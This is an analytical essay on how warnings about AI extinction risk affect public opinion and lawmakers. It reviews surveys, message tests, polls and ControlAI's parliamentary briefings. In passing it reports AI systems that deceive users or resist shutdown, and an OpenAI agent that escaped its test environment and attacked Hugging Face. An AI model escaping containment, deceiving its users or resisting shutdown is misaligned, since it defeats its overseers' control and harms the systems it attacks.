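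A superintelligence warning describes an extreme threat but gives most people little to do about it. Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a newspaper reader cannot stop a company from training a model. She can sign a petition, but it will help only if many other people sign it, a government responds and, on most accounts, other governments cooperate. Much of the evidence on fear appeals concerns health, where people have more control, so the average effect may overstate how well fear appeals about AI work.

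Research on climate change suggests that the kind of fear matters too. According to Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions*, researchers assessed ten emotions in 418 people in the UK. People who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to. This would fit Witte's model if dread includes a sense that nothing will help. However, the researchers measured the emotions people already had rather than inducing fear, so some other difference between fearful and dreading people could explain the result.

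### Mock articles about benefits and risks

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen of Georgia State University tested longer messages about AI in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they surveyed about 3,000 Americans from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, a second group read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and a third read a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the first said AI would give pupils personalized teaching, and the second said pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

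| Outcome | Effect of the article on benefits | Effect of the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Trust that science solves problems | No significant change | −0.22 |
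| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

A shift of 0.80 on a seven-point scale is large for an article that takes two minutes to read. The article on risks had more effect than the one on benefits, and it changed beliefs about AI far more than it changed support for regulation. So even a warning that changes people's beliefs about AI may have much less effect on the policies they support.

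The comparison with the control group is flawed, however, because Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not do the same for the control group, which had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the article groups. If the groups started out equal, the article groups each lost over a third of their members, presumably the least patient, and no longer matched the control group. The researchers may instead have assigned more people to the control group from the start, in which case the bias would be smaller.

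The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, because the article on risks dealt mostly with errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and poorer schooling. Palm and colleagues describe a closer test from 2021, in which Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who saw it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Palm and colleagues suggest that one sentence was too short to have much effect. Concrete problems at school or work may also be more persuasive than the end of humanity, but the article and the sentence differed in both length and content, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

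### Beliefs about extinction

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential threats made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants in two smaller studies received fuller arguments.

At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for expecting extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote.

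That rise in the median overstates how much attendees' estimates changed. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares recorded as 50% and 70%, the midpoints. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Most of the changes were among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

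An argument plausibly affects people most when they have not heard it before. But there was no control group, so some of the change could be politeness towards a speaker who had just argued his case for an hour. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but do not remove it. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If they left because they were unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

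Field used random assignment in his survey of AI experts. He gave each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the programmer Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
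- an article from *WIRED* about preventing malicious use of AI, which avoided existential risk and served as the baseline

The experts rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the shifts could be due to chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, and one complained that his assigned reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suggests that experts hold coherent world views that a short text cannot change. This fits the pattern at Harvard, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large difference between the texts.

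### Which warnings people say would make them act

Researchers studying what gets people to act have mostly compared warnings with one another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which message would make Americans most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

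An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks.

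Messages about jobs did best overall, and messages about children also did well. Those about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons appealed mainly to Donald Trump's voters and the oldest respondents.

The result clearly shows which messages people prefer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those messages lead people to act. Nobody in the test signed anything. There was also no control group, so the message in last place might still have made people more willing to act than no message at all. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a gap between preference and action in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up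 to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore get attention without producing many campaigners.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One unpopular message sharply lowered the average for mental health. In it, a chatbot was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, although it would have needed a large increase to match higher-scoring subjects.

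Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, it argued that the AI safety movement had a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and scarce participation. It planned experiments in Britain and the United States, each with eight groups, to measure both what people intended to do and whether they took steps such as signing a petition. The British trial appeared in March 2026, and a technology founder describes it in the LessWrong essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured their willingness to act.

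The essay gives four scores on an index of that willingness:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay does not explain how Social Change Lab calculated the index, so the size of the gaps is hard to interpret. If the most mobilizing harm gets 100 by definition, a score of 14 need not mean that readers were a seventh as willing to act. Average willingness might have been 4.2 out of 7 for environmental harms and 3.9 for extinction, a small difference that would look large on the index. The order of the harms is more informative. Extinction came last here, as it did in the American test, even though the country and method were different. Environmental harms could not have ranked first in the American test because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include them.

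More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. This is the only action recorded in any of these tests of warnings, but the essay does not include the number of signers in each group. If there were eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily have been due to chance.

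Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and affected others they felt responsible for. They can be angry with a chatbot company that harms children, but a future machine gives them no one to be angry with. However, the researchers did not assign anger at random, so the angry participants may have been people who already wanted to protest about something.

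Social Change Lab has recently received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, and the lab's founder worked extensively with the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion. These ties are a reason to read the environmental message carefully before relying on its score, though random assignment and advance registration would have made it harder to favour one result. The ranking may also depend on the news. Anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that was making sexual images of real people.

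### Why extinction does badly in these tests

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages perform poorly. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them. They also engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which they cannot do with a machine takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low since ChatGPT appeared, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

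Tannenbaum's meta-analysis found that appeals such as warnings about smoking and cancer usually help, which counts against the argument that reminders of death generally make people dismiss a message. The history of nuclear weapons also counts against it. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to protest against the arms race, and the following year the film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas, influenced public opinion and policy.

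Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not abstract to people in 1983, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is probably part of the explanation. But the protesters also had a simple demand, a freeze on new weapons, which two identifiable governments could meet. Under Witte's model, such a demand should have mattered as much as the pictures.

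It is also a good explanation for a contrast in the LessWrong essay. About 300 people joined the march through London in February 2026, while a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The author takes this as confirmation of Social Change Lab's ranking. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since joining a march takes much longer than signing a petition. It also overstates how many people marched over extinction risk, because the organizers report in *One year of PauseAI UK* that half the marchers represented Pull the Plug, which campaigns on present harms.

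The people who signed in Pennsylvania opposed a specific building, and local officials had the power to refuse it. The marchers in London wanted the heads of several companies to support a pause that would probably need an international agreement. Even if both groups had been equally frightened, the Pennsylvania group had a much better reason to think that acting would work.

### The order of messages

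Campaigners can combine warnings about present harms and extinction by starting with one and moving to the other. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried this in 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

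The script that worked began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to a recent incident, future catastrophes and, finally, specific government measures, including a "kill switch" and federal testing of AI systems.

The July round's script made the case for catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. The case for catastrophe, which had seemed like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible.

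This result is useful for anyone who thinks the heads of AI companies are the best messengers. A sceptic can dismiss an executive's prediction as salesmanship, but an incident that has already happened is harder to dismiss. The evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and openly admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. Different people may also have attended. The firm recommends its order of messages but does not report testing any other, so the script might have done equally well with catastrophe at the beginning. Its memo does not give the number of participants or name a client.

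Participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants a kill switch may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. That belief might still matter for measures with greater drawbacks, such as a ban. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

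### How wording moves poll results

Polls usually measure opinion without trying to change it, but their questions still frame the subject. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much that framing matters. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked about the same bans twice, each time with a different alternative.

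| Proposal | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

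Most people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently wanted some control over AI and chose the ban because it was the only kind offered. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to a ban, but the question named no alternative, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. A campaigner could therefore truthfully cite 82%, 63% or 21% as support for stopping more powerful AI. The 21% figure is probably the best guide to how a ban would fare in a debate where someone also proposed standards.

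The wording of the alternatives also matters. The option of standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would choose no regulation after reading about those dangers. Even so, support for federal oversight was at least 59% in each of the eight ways the institute asked about it, so the preference for some oversight does not depend on how one question was worded.

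Whether a pollster mentions AI at all makes an even greater difference. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. Only an estimated 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. The countries and questions differ, so the results can't be compared precisely, but many people will evidently endorse a warning about AI that they would never have thought of themselves. Politicians have little reason to prioritize a subject they hear about only when a pollster raises it.

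Polls repeated over time could show whether real warnings have changed opinion, but the existing results conflict. The LessWrong essay cites Seismic Foundation figures in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom are affiliated with the same foundation, say this concern has held steady at around 60%. The simplest explanation would be that the poll question changed, in which case the fall may not reflect a change in opinion.

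There is some sign that worry about AI is growing in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of prominent warnings about the technology. But a rise in worry after a warning is weaker evidence of the warning's effect than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because people also read about hacking, layoffs and new models in the same weeks. To separate the effect of the September 2026 warnings from that of other news, pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them, and preferably to compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not.

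### From concern to action

The best explanation for the gap between concern and mobilization is that extinction warnings make AI seem more dangerous without making any particular action seem useful. This fits the results on fear appeals, the contrast between the march and the data centre, and the popularity of specific safeguards in polls and focus groups. It would also explain why most people favour restrictions on AI but very few campaign for them. But it remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies paired the same warning with different actions.

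Researchers could test whether a concrete demand makes people more likely to act on a warning of extinction. One group would read the warning alone, and another would read it with a demand, such as a vote next month on a bill that needs five more supporters. Two further groups would read about job losses, with and without the demand, and a control group would read nothing. Researchers would then ask everyone to sign a real petition. If the demand closed most of the gap in signatures between the extinction and job-loss groups, campaigners who fear superintelligence should change what they ask for. If it did not, the problem would lie in the warning itself, perhaps because people find it implausible or too remote.

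Even that experiment would leave out much of what happens in politics, where people hear a warning many times and also hear the reply. Dennis Chong and James Druckman have studied the effects of repetition and opposing messages on other issues. In experiments they published in 2007, people who heard opposing frames were influenced mainly by the stronger argument, and repeating a weak argument did little to make it more persuasive. In 2010 they reported that when opposing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the earlier one's effect had faded.

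If the same holds for AI, a warning tested alone in a survey will usually be less effective in public, where Jensen Huang or Marc Andreessen can answer it the next day. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found that participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, which suggests that this reply might not weaken the warning much. But Engagious tested the scripts' appeal and did not report people's opinions after they had heard both and had time to forget one.

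The effect of a warning could also grow over time. A reader who does nothing after one article may join a campaign two years later, when a friend invites her or an accident makes the danger seem real. A survey taken right after the article would miss this. A survey taken right after a book talk would count someone as persuaded if he raised his estimate of the risk of extinction, even if he returned to his old opinion by the following month. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the night, and Field did not check whether opinions lasted either.

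## How framing affects policymakers

Legislators read the same news as everyone else, but they also hear from staff, party colleagues, lobbyists and organized voters. A warning may therefore be more or less effective with them than with the public. Researchers have tested messages about AI on legislators much less than on the public, and the best experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared.

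### Where legislators get their opinions

Legislators have little time for any one subject. García Martínez leads parliamentary briefings for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes British parliamentary offices of two to five people who must keep up with all the legislation passing through Parliament as well as their constituents' problems. Few of them have time to look for technical papers, so they rely on whoever explains the subject to them.

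Good explanations can change what legislators do. When the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed American state legislators on pending bills, they became more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and so did colleagues who shared their offices, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). Christian Fong, another political scientist, found that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills. So persuading one well-informed legislator with a warning may gain several votes, including those of people who never heard the warning.

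CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators choose which issues to take up partly in response to local constituents, national politicians and, especially, politically active party supporters. A legislator who privately fears superintelligence may therefore do nothing about it until these groups raise the issue.

Companies also have far more access to governments than campaigners do. British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings related to AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. At the department responsible for AI, such meetings outnumbered those with everyone else by almost nine to one. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García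 Martínez quotes. Those lobbyists also worked on other subjects, and a meeting doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded. But a legislator who hears a warning will probably hear the industry's response soon afterwards.

### Stories and facts in 7,300 inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories about AI get legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of nearly all American state legislators (about 7,300). They randomly sent each office one of six versions of the email, which combined three types of content with two ways of framing AI.

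- The narrative emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a man whom facial recognition software had misidentified.
- The expert emails gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet.
- The control emails described the think tank and linked to its website.

Half the versions stressed economic and technological competition, and the other half stressed ethics and effects on society. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

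Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails with narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that narratives were as effective as expert information, even on such a technical subject. In an article for the London School of Economics, they add that the ethical versions engaged legislators in both parties as much as the economic versions did. Legislators responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

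These percentages are relative to the control group, and Schiff and Schiff do not report the control group's rate or an interval for the increases in their summaries of the experiment. Suppose each type of content went to a third of the offices and 5% of the control group engaged. Then 6.7% of the offices that received narratives would have engaged, or about 40 more offices out of 2,430. The 95% interval for the increase would run from about 7% to 60%, which is much too wide to distinguish the effect of narratives from that of expert information. If only 2% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase could easily be due to chance.

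Clicking a link also shows little about how a legislator will vote. A staff member may have opened it, and part of the increase may reflect curiosity, since a story or a fact sheet is more inviting than an organization's home page. Zelizer's briefings are better evidence about policy because co-sponsoring a bill is a public commitment.

None of the six emails concerned superintelligence. The ethical story was about a real man's arrest, and no one can tell such a story about human extinction. Personal stories seem to help on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials in which researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use to legislators already interested in it. If legislators respond mainly to people and events, campaigners would probably do better citing the recent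 cases of AI systems hacking companies than making predictions. That would match what Engagious heard in its focus groups.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can show whether officials' opinions changed as warnings became more common. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in April and May 2022, and another 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway between the two surveys.

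| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The rise in support for regulation is much too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 24 points. A change in the sample's party mix can't explain it either, since Republicans made up a slightly larger share in 2023.

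Support for particular policies, such as bias audits or stronger antitrust rules, did not change significantly. This may mean that officials wanted the government to act but were no surer what it should do. But each official rated only five of the 15 policies, so each policy got about 170 answers per survey, too few to detect a modest change. None of the policies would have paused or banned the development of more powerful AI.

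Officials' expectations about specific effects of AI up to 2050 also seemed stable, but that result depends partly on how Hatz and colleagues treated "I don't know" answers. In the main analysis, they counted these answers as neutral. When they instead estimated what those respondents would have answered, officials had become significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation.

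The growing pessimism about the period up to 2100 is what one would expect if warnings about superintelligence had reached local government. But between the two surveys, officials could also try ChatGPT, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and AI was constantly in the news. The surveys can't separate the effects of these developments from those of the warnings. They also had different respondents, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. Neither survey included a question about extinction, so an official who expected AI to have a negative effect may have been thinking about jobs.

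The second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May. Researchers might learn more by comparing officials who answered before that date with those who answered after it. Both groups would have experienced the same events over the previous year, although people who answer a survey promptly may differ from those who put it off.

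In their one experiment, Hatz and colleagues asked a randomly selected group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials whether AI's effect on the country up to 2100 would be positive or negative, on a scale from −2 to 2. Answers from the prompted group were 0.12 points more positive, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.27, so the prompt may have had no effect. The prompt mentioned no danger, so the experiment tested the effect of long-term thinking rather than of a warning.

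In the surveys, 54% of local officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Such officials may be easy to persuade, but they have little reason to listen. Members of a national legislature may respond differently because they have more staff and more power over AI companies.

### ControlAI's briefings

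ControlAI has warned legislators directly about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and the rest with staff alone. Of these, 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and most of the others for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She explained the risk and asked them to support a short public statement. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive users or resist being shut down were not programmed to do so.

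The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialized AI helps science and medicine, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staff and members of Parliament who saw an early version had told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". lgonza reports 125 signatures by 5 May, about 9% of all British parliamentarians, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 at the end of July. About 48.5% of people who had not signed before their meeting went on to sign.

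The politicians' signatures are good evidence that the word "extinction" does not stop politicians from signing a statement. They are weaker evidence that the politicians accept the warning, because the statement only reports what others have said about extinction. A member of the governing party could sign just because he wanted the government to keep its promise on regulation. lgonza goes too far in saying that the signatories recognized the risk of extinction.

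The 48.5% figure also doesn't measure how much difference the briefings made. Parliamentarians who agree to meet a group called ControlAI probably worry about AI already, and some signed without a meeting. If 40% of those who attended would have signed after reading an email, the briefings would have persuaded about one in 12 attendees. García Martínez herself mentions two other causes, the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. To estimate the effect of the briefings, ControlAI would need to know what share of similar parliamentarians signed without one.

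lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on subjects such as climate change and leaving the European Union, and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for a team of about three. But those campaigns asked for different things in different years, so the comparison says more about ControlAI's efficiency than about the effect of its message. lgonza and a co-author also belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they openly acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

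García Martínez believes that support spread faster once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, because they introduced her to colleagues. That would fit Zelizer's and Fong's findings. But the published totals do not show the faster growth continuing. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after about a year of briefings, and added roughly 25 in the next five months. It may already have persuaded the people who were easiest to persuade.

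Some supporters have gone beyond signing. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. One of them, Alex Sobel, also introduced a ControlAI bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. These actions show more commitment than a signature, but they involve a small number of enthusiasts.

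ControlAI's American work is more recent. In about nine months, its staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These figures measure effort and don't show how many legislators changed their minds.

The British result contrasts with tests on the public, in which messages about extinction came last. One likely reason is that parliamentarians have more ways to act than newspaper readers. Even so, one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions practical steps earlier in her briefings, which is consistent with Kim Witte's theory of fear appeals.

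### Looking for the warnings in legislators' words

If the warnings influence legislators, legislators should mention extinction more often in their speeches over time. Several researchers have analysed how politicians talk about AI, but their methods are poorly suited to measuring such a change. Leach studied 15 hours of Senate hearings with 21 witnesses, mostly from the technology industry, and looked for themes instead of counting words. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tracked economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, with no separate category for extinction.

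*What Washington says about AGI*, a rougher analysis posted on LessWrong in January 2026, covers all of Congress. It used one AI model to collect every member's public statements about AI and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and how much each worried about existential risk and competition with China. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. By these scores, only about 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously.

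About a third of those 20 were mainly worried about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Don Beyer, a Democrat, reasoned more like Huw Price and said that even a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity was too large to ignore.

Most of the members of Congress who worried most about existential risk were Democrats. However, this pattern rests on a few people, the LessWrong author calls the scores noisy, and the analysis predates Congress's reaction to the warnings of September 2026. A partisan divide matters because party cues could soon replace briefings as the main influence on legislators. American AI policy seemed bipartisan at first. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* examines how partisanship takes hold, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies from three states.

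Campaigners can also fit the warning into a frame that legislators already use. In June 2025, Beall (2025) told a House committee on competition with China that America was in two races, one against China and the other of "humanity against time and our own creation". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system, and that Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. These reactions suggest that a warning can hold the attention of a committee set up to deal with something else, but they may not affect how members later vote.

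The warnings seem less prominent in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a hand-coded study of Swedish opinion pieces and other argumentative texts, reports that after ChatGPT's release, writers put more emphasis on short-term risks and seldom discussed long-term ones. Academics led the debate more than politicians did. The study doesn't cover parliament, but a legislator who followed the public debate would rarely have come across the extinction warning.

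### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned legislators to hear a warning of extinction and then recorded what they did about policy. Schiff and Schiff's randomized experiment did not include such a warning, ControlAI did not choose at random whom to warn, and Zelizer measured co-sponsorship of bills on other subjects.

An experiment on framing could use similar AI safety bills pending in several American states. The same person would brief every legislator for the same length of time and ask each to co-sponsor the local bill, varying only the reason given. One group would hear that superintelligence could end humanity, another that chatbots have harmed children, and a third that AI systems have broken into companies' computers. A fourth would hear a neutral summary of the bill. The researchers would compare co-sponsorship after two months and votes at the end of the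 session, when lobbyists would have had time to respond.

The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of the neutral group co-sponsored the bill, researchers would need about 700 legislators in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Congress has only 535 members, so American researchers would have to use state legislatures. Zelizer also found that information spreads between office mates, which would reduce the differences between groups. Assigning whole offices to the same message would limit this problem but require even more legislators.

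ControlAI could run a cheaper test of its briefings by drawing lots to decide which parliamentarians to invite first, since its three or so advisers cannot approach all of Britain's roughly 1,400 at once. After a few months, it could compare everyone on the early list, including those who declined a meeting, with everyone still waiting. Including those who declined would avoid the bias of counting only people who were willing to meet.

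Testing the extinction message itself would be more awkward for a campaign group. García Martínez warns against changing the message to suit the listener, because legislators compare notes and stop trusting people who tell them different things. ControlAI could follow this advice and still run a test by giving every legislator the same arguments, with extinction first for half of them and last for the rest.

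## The insider warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, but by early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. The episode is probably the best available test of whether such warnings change policy, but it has no control group, and an election and a series of AI security incidents happened in the same few months.

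### How a subject gets onto the agenda

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to learn why some subjects suddenly became important there. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams of activity that run largely apart from one another:

- Problems are conditions that people think the government should do something about, often because of a crisis or a worrying statistic.
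- Policies are the proposals that officials, academics and campaigners work on for years, whether or not anyone is paying attention.
- Politics includes elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

Kingdon thought major change was likely only when the three streams came together. He called such a moment a policy window and found that these windows tend to close quickly, because people either feel they have dealt with the problem or give up on it. He also distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A warning could put superintelligence on the governmental agenda without getting it onto the decision agenda.

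In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how crises affect agendas, Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Birkland also found that events have more effect when an organized group is ready to use them. After earthquakes, Congress discussed the prevention measures that scientists and engineers had long been asking for, but after hurricanes, which had no such lobby, it mostly discussed relief.

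A warning is at best a borderline focusing event, because it does no harm itself and listeners have to take the speaker's word that harm will come. A better example from 2026 came in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, carrying out 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

### The July statement

The employees' statement came out on 28 July, soon after that attack. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, all signing as individuals.

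*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington only to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", which is much closer to a superintelligence warning than anything in the joint text.

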